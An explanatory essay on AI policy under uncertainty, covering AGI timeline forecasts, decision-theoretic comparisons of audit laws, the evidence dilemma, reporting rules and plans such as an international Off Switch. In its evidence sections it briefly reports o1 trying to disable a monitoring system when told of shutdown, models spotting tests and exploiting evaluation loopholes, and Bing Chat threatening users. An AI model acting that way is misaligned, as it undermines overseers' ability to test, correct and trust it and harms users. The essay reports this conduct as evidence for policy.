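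Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead found that this method gave dates similar to those from two others, which extrapolate task length and company revenue. This agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. It would be more persuasive if separate teams had produced it, because the same three people chose the inputs for all the methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

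With the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Bengio and colleagues turn their wide range for 2030 into four scenarios instead of choosing a date. If progress stalls, AI will quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of supervision. If progress slows, AI systems will be useful assistants. If it continues, they will complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer. If it accelerates, they will match or surpass people at cognitive work and revise their own strategies as circumstances change. In the stall scenario, gains hit fundamental limits after 2025. Improvements in 2026 are evidence against a stall that early, though one could still begin later.

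| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's median expert | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | 2050 |
| Panel's median superforecaster | Same | Same (80% likely) | 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated Coder | Unclear at the time | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April | Automated Coder | Unclear at the time | Mid-2030 |
| Halstead, later in 2026 | Automated Coder | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
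| OECD scenarios | State of AI in 2030 | None | Four scenarios, no probabilities |

Some of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions. Replacing one company's programmers is much easier than outperforming strong professionals in every desk job. The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts also assume that no government slows AI down, while the panelists could account for that possibility.

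Experts and superforecasters still disagree when they forecast the same measure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time on METR's benchmark. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. By May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that figure doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours in late 2026. If it doubled every seven months, the older rate, it would do so in early 2027. The typical expert therefore expected the trend to slow sharply. That could be right, since difficulty for AI seems to rise faster once tasks take more than half an hour. Clearer definitions wouldn't remove the disagreement, because it is about what will happen.

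### The forecasters' past errors

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters put the probability that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because an event with a 2.3% probability should still happen about once in 43 times. But the 2026 panel also seems to have been too cautious. Its median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and Mythos came close to that before the survey closed.

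Both errors suggest that the panel's later dates may also be too late. This is weak evidence, though, because the errors concern subjects with checkable answers, while the panel's definition of AGI covers every desk job.

The AI Futures Project has made the opposite mistake. By its own grading, events have moved at about 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. The scenario also had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group sees no sign that this has happened. The group's earlier model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder. Lifland distrusted the model and kept his own median at 2030, which he now thinks looks better.

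Correcting each group's forecasts for known errors would bring them closer together, but a legislature would still face a wide range of dates and have no reliable way to choose one.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a legislature can require independent audits of frontier developers now (A), wait (B), or pass a law now that takes effect when an AI model passes a capability test (C). AI progress will be either fast or slow. The invented numbers below combine the harm done by AI with the cost of regulation, in arbitrary units.

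| Option | Loss if progress is fast | Loss if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| A: audits now | 20 | 30 |
| B: wait | 100 | 0 |
| C: audits after a test | 35 | 10 |

If progress is fast, immediate audits prevent most of the harm, while the conditional law allows some harm before the auditors start work. If progress is slow, waiting causes no loss. Immediate audits cause a loss of 30 because companies pay for years of inspections that find little, and early rules may lock in a poor way of auditing. The conditional law causes a loss of 10 from drafting, preparation and testing.

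Let p be the probability of fast progress. An option's expected loss is its average loss, weighted by how likely each future is:

- A: 20p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 10p
- B: 100p
- C: 35p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 25p

B is better than C when 100p is less than 10 + 25p, or p is below 10/75 (about 0.13). C is better than A when 10 + 25p is less than 30 − 10p, or p is below 20/35 (about 0.57). The legislature should therefore wait (B) if p is below 0.13, pass the conditional law (C) if p is between 0.13 and 0.57, and require audits now (A) if p is above 0.57.

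Two legislators who put p at 15% and 55% disagree widely about the future but should vote for the same law, because the best choice is the same at both values. An analyst can avoid a lot of argument by first finding the thresholds at which the best choice changes, then checking whether any of them lies between the disputed estimates.

Disagreement among experts sometimes changes which choice is better. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues report estimates from such a pilot of the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If that is what the legislature means by fast progress, the conditional law has the lower expected loss at the experts' median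 (15, against 20 for waiting), while waiting has the lower expected loss at the superforecasters' median (8, against 12 for the law).

If "fast" instead means an Automated Coder by January 2030, immediate audits are narrowly better at Halstead's 60%, with an expected loss of 24 against 25. The definition of "fast" can affect the advice as much as the choice of expert. The losses would also have to change with the definition, because the two events would do different amounts of harm.

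An analyst can also compare the options without probabilities by using regret, which in this example is the loss from the chosen option minus the loss from the best option for the future that occurs. The best option is A if progress is fast, with a loss of 20, and B if it is slow, with a loss of 0.

| Option | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: audits now | 0 | 30 | 30 |
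| B: wait | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| C: audits after a test | 15 | 10 | 15 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is C. C isn't the best option in either future, but it is close to the best in both.

A cautious legislator might instead minimise the worst possible loss. That rule favours A, whose worst loss is 30, compared with 35 for C. The two rules differ because regret ignores harm that no available option would have prevented, which accounts for 20 of C's 35 units. So even without probabilities, the legislature still has to decide what it wants to avoid.

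Minimax regret is also easy to manipulate. Suppose an opponent of regulation adds a third future in which any audit law drives the leading developers abroad, causing a loss of 400 under A or C and none under B. The largest regrets are now 400 for A, 80 for B and 400 for C, so the rule favours B, waiting. It would favour B even if everyone thought the new future had a one-in-a-million chance, which would add only 0.0004 to the expected loss of A or C.

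A supporter of immediate audits could do something similar by proposing a temporary ban on larger training runs, with a loss of 0 if progress is fast and 60 if it is slow. In the original two futures, the largest regrets become 30 for A, 100 for B, 35 for C and 60 for the ban. Adding the ban changes the rule's recommendation from C to A, even though the rule does not recommend the ban itself.

### Robust decision making

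Real decisions require considering more than two possible futures. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a book from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, sets out a way to compare strategies across hundreds to millions of futures. The method is now known as robust decision making. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

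The method is for deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues use that term when analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the various outcomes are, or how to value them. Analysts and stakeholders begin by listing four things:

- the uncertainties they can't control, such as the pace of AI progress and the reliability of a capability test;
- the actions they could take, such as A, B and C;
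- the relationships that connect actions to results, such as how much harm an audit prevents;
- the measures by which different people would judge the results.

A computer then combines different values of the uncertainties to create a large set of futures, and simulates every strategy in each one. For strategy j in future f, judged by value system m, the regret is

regret = (best performance of any strategy in f) − (performance of j in f)

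with both performances measured by m. This is the calculation from the audit example, with performance in place of loss. A strategy is robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and value systems. Analysts then search for the futures in which the leading strategy does badly, revise it and run the comparison again.

Lempert and colleagues created this version partly to deal with known faults in minimax regret, the statistician Leonard Savage's rule, on which they built. Savage had already noted, among other faults, that the rule is sensitive to improbable disasters and that participants can easily influence the result by lying about their beliefs. A robust strategy can fail in a few extreme futures and still be acceptable, as long as the decision-maker knows which futures those are.

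Lempert and colleagues demonstrated their method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They tried fixed near-term policies, including staying the course, speeding up slightly and making a crash effort, and none was robust. They then tried a "safety valve" strategy, which set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted policy each year to reach them unless the cost became too high. This strategy performed well over a wide range of futures under four different value systems. RAND colleagues standing in for stakeholders then invented surprises to test whether it would fail. Lempert and colleagues intended the exercise only to demonstrate the method and make no policy recommendations from it.

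The method suits decisions about AI, and some of the necessary pieces exist. Bengio and colleagues provide scenarios, call contingency planning across them "essential" and want regulation that can adapt or remain robust to changes in the rate of progress. But they don't test any policies against their scenarios. The AI Futures Project has a public model that is close to what a robust analysis needs. It simulates many possible futures and, after a recent change, can also estimate the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

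It would still need several rival models. Someone who doubts that faster coding leads to general automation would dismiss most of the futures the AI Futures Project's model generates, however many times it ran. The analyst would also have to say how bad each result is, and the recommendation can depend heavily on that. In the audit example, halving the loss from waiting in the fast future, from 100 to 50, raises the probability below which waiting is best from 0.13 to 0.40. (C still has the smallest largest regret, which is some evidence that it is robust.)

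Lempert and colleagues think the method's main weakness is that the futures it considers may be too similar. They would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one, because people can examine and remove a doubtful future later but can't examine one that nobody entered. The audit example assumes that the capability test works, so it leaves out futures in which the test fails.

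### What an if-then commitment needs

Option C is an if-then commitment, a type of adaptive strategy. Lempert and colleagues use that term for strategies in which people act now and plan in advance how to change course as they learn more. For example, a company might launch a product in one city and expand only if it sells.

The approach can also make agreement easier. For example, Lempert and colleagues suggest that an environmental study before a construction project may attract the most support when everyone believes its result will decide whether building goes ahead. Similarly, a legislator who expects slow progress can vote for C believing the audits will never begin, and one who expects fast progress can vote for it believing they will begin soon.

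The commitment needs a trigger that people can measure. "When AI becomes dangerous" wouldn't work because the legislators' original disagreement would lead them to disagree about whether that had happened. The amount of computing power used in training is much easier to measure, but it may stop being a good indicator of danger. Bengio and colleagues note that if algorithms keep improving at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a model's capabilities by 2030 with 10 to 100 times less computing power. A trigger based only on computing power would then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

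A capability test measures something closer to what the legislature cares about. It can still trigger the law too early, since a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may be unable to build working software. The result may also be too imprecise to show whether a threshold has been crossed, as METR's estimate of 1.9 was for Anthropic's threshold of two. A good commitment therefore includes a rule for unclear results and names the person who interprets them.

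The trigger also needs a response that is ready to use. Suppose the work of hiring auditors and writing standards starts only when the test is met, and takes a year. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, it will have grown eightfold by the time the audits begin. Even if it doubles every seven months, it will have more than tripled. The legislature should either set the trigger well below the level it fears or do the hiring and drafting beforehand.

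Finally, someone must be bound to act. The companies that would pay for the audits have a strong reason to argue that the test was flawed, and an agency that isn't bound to act may agree with them. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices, hoping the problem will go away or become somebody else's. A frontier developer's voluntary commitment is especially weak because the company can rewrite its own trigger. A legislature can also rewrite a trigger, but it has to do so in public and with enough votes.

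Even a well-written trigger can fail if the test misses the capability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Testers can also underestimate a model by using it badly. For example, earlier models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step.

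An analyst can add a missed trigger to the example. If progress is fast and the test misses it, C has the same outcome as B, a loss of 100 instead of 35. Let m be the probability of a miss. C's expected regret in the fast future is then 15 + 65m, which exceeds A's largest regret of 30 once m is above about 0.23. C is therefore the better choice only if the test would catch the capability more than about 77% of the time, assuming that immediate audits don't depend on the same test. If the analyst instead treats the missed test as a separate future, with no probability, C's largest regret rises to 80 and A is the better choice.

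The legislature could make C less dependent on one test by adding other triggers, such as a serious incident or a fixed date on which audits begin unless legislators vote to postpone them. With a fixed date, anyone who wanted to avoid the audits would have to win a vote. But if progress is slow, the audits would begin on that date anyway and find little.

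## How much evidence is needed before acting?

A conditional law specifies what evidence will trigger audits, but a legislature must still decide how much evidence it needs before passing any law. If it waits for proof of harm, it may act too late to prevent that harm. But a law based on a guess may be ineffective and stay in force for years.

### The evidence dilemma

AI's capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and that waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm.

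In July 2026 a United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), described the same dilemma with more emphasis on the risk of acting too late. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second, so the two diagnoses are not independent. The idea predates the current debate. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) credits it to Collingridge, who observed that a technology is easy to change before anyone can see why it should be changed, and expensive to change afterwards. He didn't think the problem was insurmountable, and the panel doesn't either.

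The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found only limited evidence of what they achieve. Policymakers are therefore short of evidence about remedies as well as risks. UN News (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at the launch, "do not wait". That was his own conclusion, since the panel's mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy. A government could agree with him about the urgency and still not know which measure to adopt.

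### The case for a high standard of proof

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements.

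They also quote a more careful version from *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by seventeen researchers. It accepts that policy can begin before the science is complete, but asks for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, meaning measures that are costly or hard to undo.

There are good reasons for that standard. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skill as well as instructions. If materials are the main obstacle, checking the customers of companies that sell them could prevent more attacks than restricting AI models, and it would also stop attackers who never use AI. A legislature can't tell which measure is better without evidence about each step. It also needs to know the marginal risk, which is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with a search engine. A law that withholds instructions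 anyone can find online would impose burdens without protecting anyone.

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence because there are no past cases against which to calibrate a prediction. Looking for thresholds, as in the audit example, partly avoids this objection, but someone must still judge which side of a threshold is more plausible.

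### Who produces the evidence, and about what

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a policymaker who waits for enough of it will systematically neglect some problems.

Much of the bias comes from the companies. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. The company fixed the faults but didn't publish a report on the decisions that had led to them. Three years later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that companies still largely designed the methods for testing their own models' safety.

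Companies also fund and employ many of the researchers who might check them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen people who called for a high standard of evidence had company ties that the article didn't disclose. They should have been disclosed, and several of the five have since listed their positions in print. But these ties don't make their argument wrong, including the point about biological materials.

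Even if every company were candid, the evidence would still be biased, because some harms are much easier to measure than others. Developers can readily find and train away a model's openly hostile statements about an ethnic group, but the model may still describe members of that group in subtly less favourable ways, which are much harder to detect. Safety tests can also measure something other than safety. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly tracked a model's general capability.

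Rare disasters are even harder to judge from past experience. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Engineers took some reassurance from that record, but it justified little, because even with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each launch, nine in a row would succeed about 39% of the time. A few years of AI use without a catastrophe is similarly weak evidence about a danger that would appear only occasionally, and even weaker if the next models can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

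Findings from one country also may not hold in another. According to the UN panel, American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of about 15% since AI spread, while Danish data show almost no effect. Most economic studies cover rich countries and large firms, so a labour minister in a poorer country could wait for more of them and still not know whether to expect the American or the Danish result.

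### Tobacco, fossil fuels and false alarms

Companies can exploit a demand for proof. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) traces how this happened with cigarettes. Good studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. That year the manufacturers paid for public statements stressing that the science was uncertain. The US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. In 1965, as Casper and colleagues note, a cancer doctor still told Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". The first federal rule, in 1966, required each packet to carry a single line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health".

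Energy companies behaved similarly. According to Bommasani and colleagues, researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the risks of burning more fossil fuel, six months after an engineer had warned the institute's task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

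The tobacco and oil cases are strong evidence that a company with something to lose may hide what it knows and call for more research, but weaker evidence for acting before anyone knows whether the danger is real. The tobacco companies had proof in their files, whereas nobody has proof that advanced AI will or won't escape human control. So these cases support compulsory disclosure more directly than they support early restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues also say they don't assume that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies.

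Tobacco and climate change are also a biased sample, because the warnings about both turned out to be right. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) picks cases where the warnings were wrong. People once feared that novels, comic books, lifts and video games would do terrible harm, and lawmakers often responded with restrictions that now look foolish. Neither set of cases shows how often such warnings are right or includes a technology very much like advanced AI.

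### What counts as evidence

Newsom asked for the California report in the same month he vetoed SB 1047. Five of the seventeen researchers who had called for a high standard of evidence helped to lead, write or advise on it. The report's position is less restrictive than his veto message might suggest, because it doesn't limit evidence to harm that has already happened. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

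They count three other kinds of evidence alongside observed harm: comparison with historical cases, such as tobacco; modelling and simulation, which the oil companies' scientists used to good effect; and adversarial testing, in which researchers try to make a system misbehave. In one such test, OpenAI's o1 model tried to switch off a monitoring system 5% of the time after testers indicated to it that it was being watched and would be shut down. Nobody was hurt, but the result is relevant to someone deciding how closely to supervise such models. Medicine can favour randomised trials because its science is mature. The science of testing AI is young, so an equally strict rule would exclude most of what anyone knows about it.

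A broad definition of evidence needs a way to rank that evidence, because a determined person can build a model that predicts almost anything. Climate modellers could check their work against decades of temperature records and against each other's models. AI forecasters have a record of only a few years, with errors in both directions. A projection of AI capabilities deserves some weight under the California approach, though much less than a climate projection. Policymakers should give more weight to tests that outsiders can repeat.

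### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs the procedures developers follow. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

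They list fifteen such measures. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, and developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let outsiders do the same, monitor systems after release, and report serious incidents. Developers would also have to document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures. Officials would see the full documents, and the public would see a redacted version. This arrangement would have helped with METR's study of Anthropic, where the company removed the most informative evidence from the public version.

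Adding up the entries in Casper and colleagues' comparison of seven jurisdictions, made in February 2025, gives these totals:

| Jurisdiction | Adopted in full | Adopted in part | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
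| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States each had only one measure in place, a government institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. The totals give every measure equal weight, though some surely matter more than others, and an enacted law may produce little useful information.

The American row has changed most visibly since then, through state law. California and New York have passed transparency laws for frontier developers, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. But in July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that, although some disclosures were compulsory, government experts still mainly received the test results that developers chose to share. Developers also had no common standard for analysing how people use their models without invading users'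 privacy.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their list. Some companies will say the paperwork is too burdensome, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. This answer applies less well to a smaller developer that has made no such promises and has no compliance department. Others fear that the list will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply, convincingly, that if it does, it will be because the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

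### What better information is worth

The audit example can put a number on all this. The legislature can require audits now (A), wait (B), or pass a law that takes effect after a capability test (C). If the probability of fast progress is 0.3, the expected losses are:

- A: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 30 = 27
- B: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30
- C: 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 10 = 17.5

The best choice without further information is C, with a loss of 17.5. Suppose the legislature could learn which future is coming before it votes. It would choose A if progress will be fast, and lose 20, or B if progress will be slow, and lose nothing. Its average loss would be 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6.

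The information is therefore worth up to 17.5 − 6 = 11.5. If it costs less than that, the legislature should buy it. Decision theorists call this a value-of-information problem, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

Real reports are sometimes wrong. Suppose they correctly identify the coming future with the same probability whether progress will be fast or slow:

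| Reports are right | Best use of them | Expected loss | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | Choose C whatever they indicate | 17.5 | 0 |
| 80% | A if they indicate fast, B if slow | 15 | 2.5 |
| 90% | Same | 10.5 | 7 |
| 100% | Same | 6 | 11.5 |

Reports that are right 70% of the time have no value here because they can't change the vote. A report of fast progress would raise the probability of fast progress from 0.3 to 0.5, and a report of slow progress would lower it to about 0.16, but C is the best option anywhere between 0.13 and 0.57. The reports become useful only once they are right about 74% of the time, and their value then rises steeply with accuracy. A rule that lets companies choose what to disclose could easily produce less accurate reports than that, so most of the rule's value may depend on outside checks.

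Legislators who disagree about how likely fast AI progress is can still agree to gather information. One who gives it a 5% chance would vote to wait, and one who gives it an 80% chance would vote for immediate audits. Perfect information is worth 4 to the first and 6 to the second, so both should support a reporting rule that provides it at a cost of 3.

The case for delay is much weaker. Waiting without learning anything has an expected loss of 30, which is worse than either law. Waiting to learn can make sense only if the answer comes soon enough. Let h be the extra harm done while the legislature waits, if progress turns out to be fast. If the wait ends with perfect information, the expected loss is 0.3 × (20 + h) = 6 + 0.3h, which is below 17.5 only when h is less than about 38. Never acting would add 80, so the answer would have to arrive before roughly half of that avoidable harm had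 become unavoidable. A politician who asks for more evidence before voting should be able to say who is collecting it, when it will be ready, and what result would change their vote.

How people learn about a technology also matters. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which happens as a company scales a technology up, from learning by waiting, which happens as time passes. Learning by doing risks scaling up something dangerous that can't be withdrawn, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. When a legislature waits, developers usually carry on, so much of the new evidence comes from learning by doing, at a pace set by companies that may bear only part of the harm.

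### Mistakes that last

The calculation assumes that the harm from a bad law is fixed, but critics of early regulation think it grows. Dickinson argues that lawmakers who act too early write answers to unsettled questions into law. Large companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules and tend to succeed, so the law ends up protecting them from new competitors. Agencies then find revising a rule so slow and legally risky that they stop trying. Carvão and colleagues also worry that detailed mandates can freeze early assumptions into law.

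Some AI rules apply to models that use a lot of computing power in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. These rules assume that new capabilities will come from pretraining, which could stop being true. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that regulators will have to adapt if new capabilities start to come from somewhere else. One of the three options it considers is to require more transparency.

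To include lasting damage in the example, let e be the extra loss that either law, A or C, causes if progress is slow and the law proves impossible to repeal. The expected loss rises to 27 + 0.7e for A and 17.5 + 0.7e for C. C, the conditional law, is still better than A, but its expected loss exceeds the 30 from waiting once e is more than about 18, which would raise its loss in the slow future from 10 to nearly 28. Someone who finds Dickinson's history persuasive might well believe the loss is that large, and would then be right to prefer waiting.

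Dickinson would leave most problems to general law, such as the rules on fraud and compensation for injury, which courts can apply to any technology. But courts need evidence too. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help someone sue them. If a developer's only pressure is liability, the developer has a reason not to write its worries down. A duty to keep records would make the general law that Dickinson favours work better.

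Early mistakes can also last when nobody legislates. The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were writing about its security weaknesses by the 1970s, and in 1988 a student's program spread out of control to 5–10% of connected machines within a day. The weaknesses stayed because, by the time the network went commercial, too many people depended on the original design. Bommasani and colleagues use this history to argue for building safety in early.

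A reporting duty is less likely than a design rule to cause this kind of damage, since it leaves developers free to build what they like. It can still go out of date, for example if it requires developers to report the computing power used in pretraining long after that has stopped mattering. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure that decides who must report, as well as adjust its threshold. Casper and colleagues think that if the measure is wrong in the meantime, a few companies will file unnecessary reports. Missing a dangerous developer because its models fell below the threshold would be a more serious error.

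## What do plans for the transition to advanced AI recommend?

With a reporting duty in place, a government would know more about what developers are doing, but it would still have to decide how to respond. If the reports showed that AI was about to take over its own development, officials could let the companies carry on, nationalise them, negotiate with China, or try to stop the work. People who write complete plans for the transition try to make that choice in advance and identify the steps that must come first.

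### How people build a plan

Some planners start from a good outcome and work backwards. Stein-Perlman (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, suggests imagining a future in which things went well, finding the conditions that made the difference, and asking how to bring them about. Suppose the good outcome is a superintelligence that people can trust, which takes years of safety research. Developers will take that time only if their rivals do too, and they will believe their rivals are doing so only if inspectors can check. Inspectors need to know where the computer chips are, so a government could start now by setting up a register of chips.

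The weakness of this method is that every link has to work. A chain of four links, each with a 70% chance of working, has only about a 24% chance of working as a whole.

Other planners start from the present and ask what people could do with the powers they already have. Stein-Perlman lists dozens of possible actions. For example, states can nationalise companies, attack foreign projects or sign treaties, and AI companies can merge, submit to audits or promise to stop and help a rival. Holden Karnofsky's "nearcasting" is a version of this approach. As Stein-Perlman explains it, the planner assumes that the key events will happen in a world much like today's, perhaps because developers build transformative AI soon and with current methods. The planner can then write about real companies and existing laws, and afterwards ask how the real future is likely to differ.

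That assumption suits some futures better than others. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes a path on which AI research speeds up quietly inside companies, and artificial general intelligence arrives while governments still work much as they do now. On another path, AI transforms the economy first, so by the time general intelligence arrives, AI is a far bigger political issue and governments may be struggling to keep up. A nearcast would be a poor guide to the second path.

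A planner who doesn't know which future is coming can write a playbook, which Stein-Perlman describes as something like a function from observations about the world to plans. The audit law that takes effect after a capability test is a playbook with one observation and one response.

Stein-Perlman also recommends giving extra attention to futures in which powerful AI arrives soon, partly because people will have time to revise their plans if it arrives late. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it means that the large number of plans for the next few years isn't evidence that powerful AI will arrive by then.

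### An off switch

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thinks superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans, might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the team says that alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals compatible with human interests, may take decades to solve. If both premises are right, developers will probably build superintelligence before anyone can control it, which the team expects would lead to human extinction.

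It therefore favours a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that could last for decades. The team recognises that this lacks political support now, so its first step is an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere if governments later decide to. Officials would learn how to monitor specialised chips and prepare for emergencies, such as an AI system that escapes from its developer. A legitimate authority, perhaps the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, could then order a pause of months or years, followed by a longer moratorium if necessary. An official who doubts that AI will ever try to harm people might still support the Off Switch, because the same powers would help against terrorists.

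The team compares its preferred scenario with three others. In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Light-Touch resembles the present, with companies in charge. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to damage them. "Lock-in" in the table means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

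| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's own judgements, and they leave out how likely governments are to achieve each scenario. The Halt's low rating for war also seems to depend on every major power joining. If one refused, the others might have to choose between using force and giving up the Halt.

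Stopping would also have serious drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, concedes that the United States would lose its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Its drafters consider the treaty worthwhile because they think racing is even riskier. That argument will persuade people who already believe alignment is hard, but it gives an official who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% much less reason to sign.

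### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could restrain one another without a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, as they call it, a government that saw a rival close to building a dominant AI system would sabotage the project. Because every government would know this, none would try to get far ahead. Alongside this deterrence, they recommend that states stay competitive and keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

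The strategy assumes that AI will soon be powerful enough to upset the military balance. It doesn't depend on alignment being hard, because a government would fear a rival's superintelligence even if the system obeyed every order. The main actors would be the United States and China, which would first have to make their threats known and learn enough about each other's projects to recognise when to act.

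*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which treats the proposal as a form of Threat of Sabotage, points out that developers' security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a foreign government to spy on the work and sabotage it. The government would also have to do both before a rival could complete its final sprint. That may be possible while training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, but the threat would weaken if developers came to need far fewer.

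The strategy's advantages are that it requires much less trust than a treaty and that the threat might work without anyone carrying it out. Governments could make the strategy more stable by letting each other inspect their projects. MIRI's team notes that they would then be building something close to an Off Switch.

### Adapting to a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, Princeton researchers who doubt that anyone can estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence, reject the premise that the transition will be fast. They predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that transformative effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, according to an Asterisk article on where they agree and disagree with *AI 2027*.

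If change takes decades, ordinary institutions have time to notice problems and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and they see less need for emergency powers or a single global authority. Existing agencies and the organisations that use AI would do most of the work. Better cybersecurity would be a reasonable place to start, since it helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

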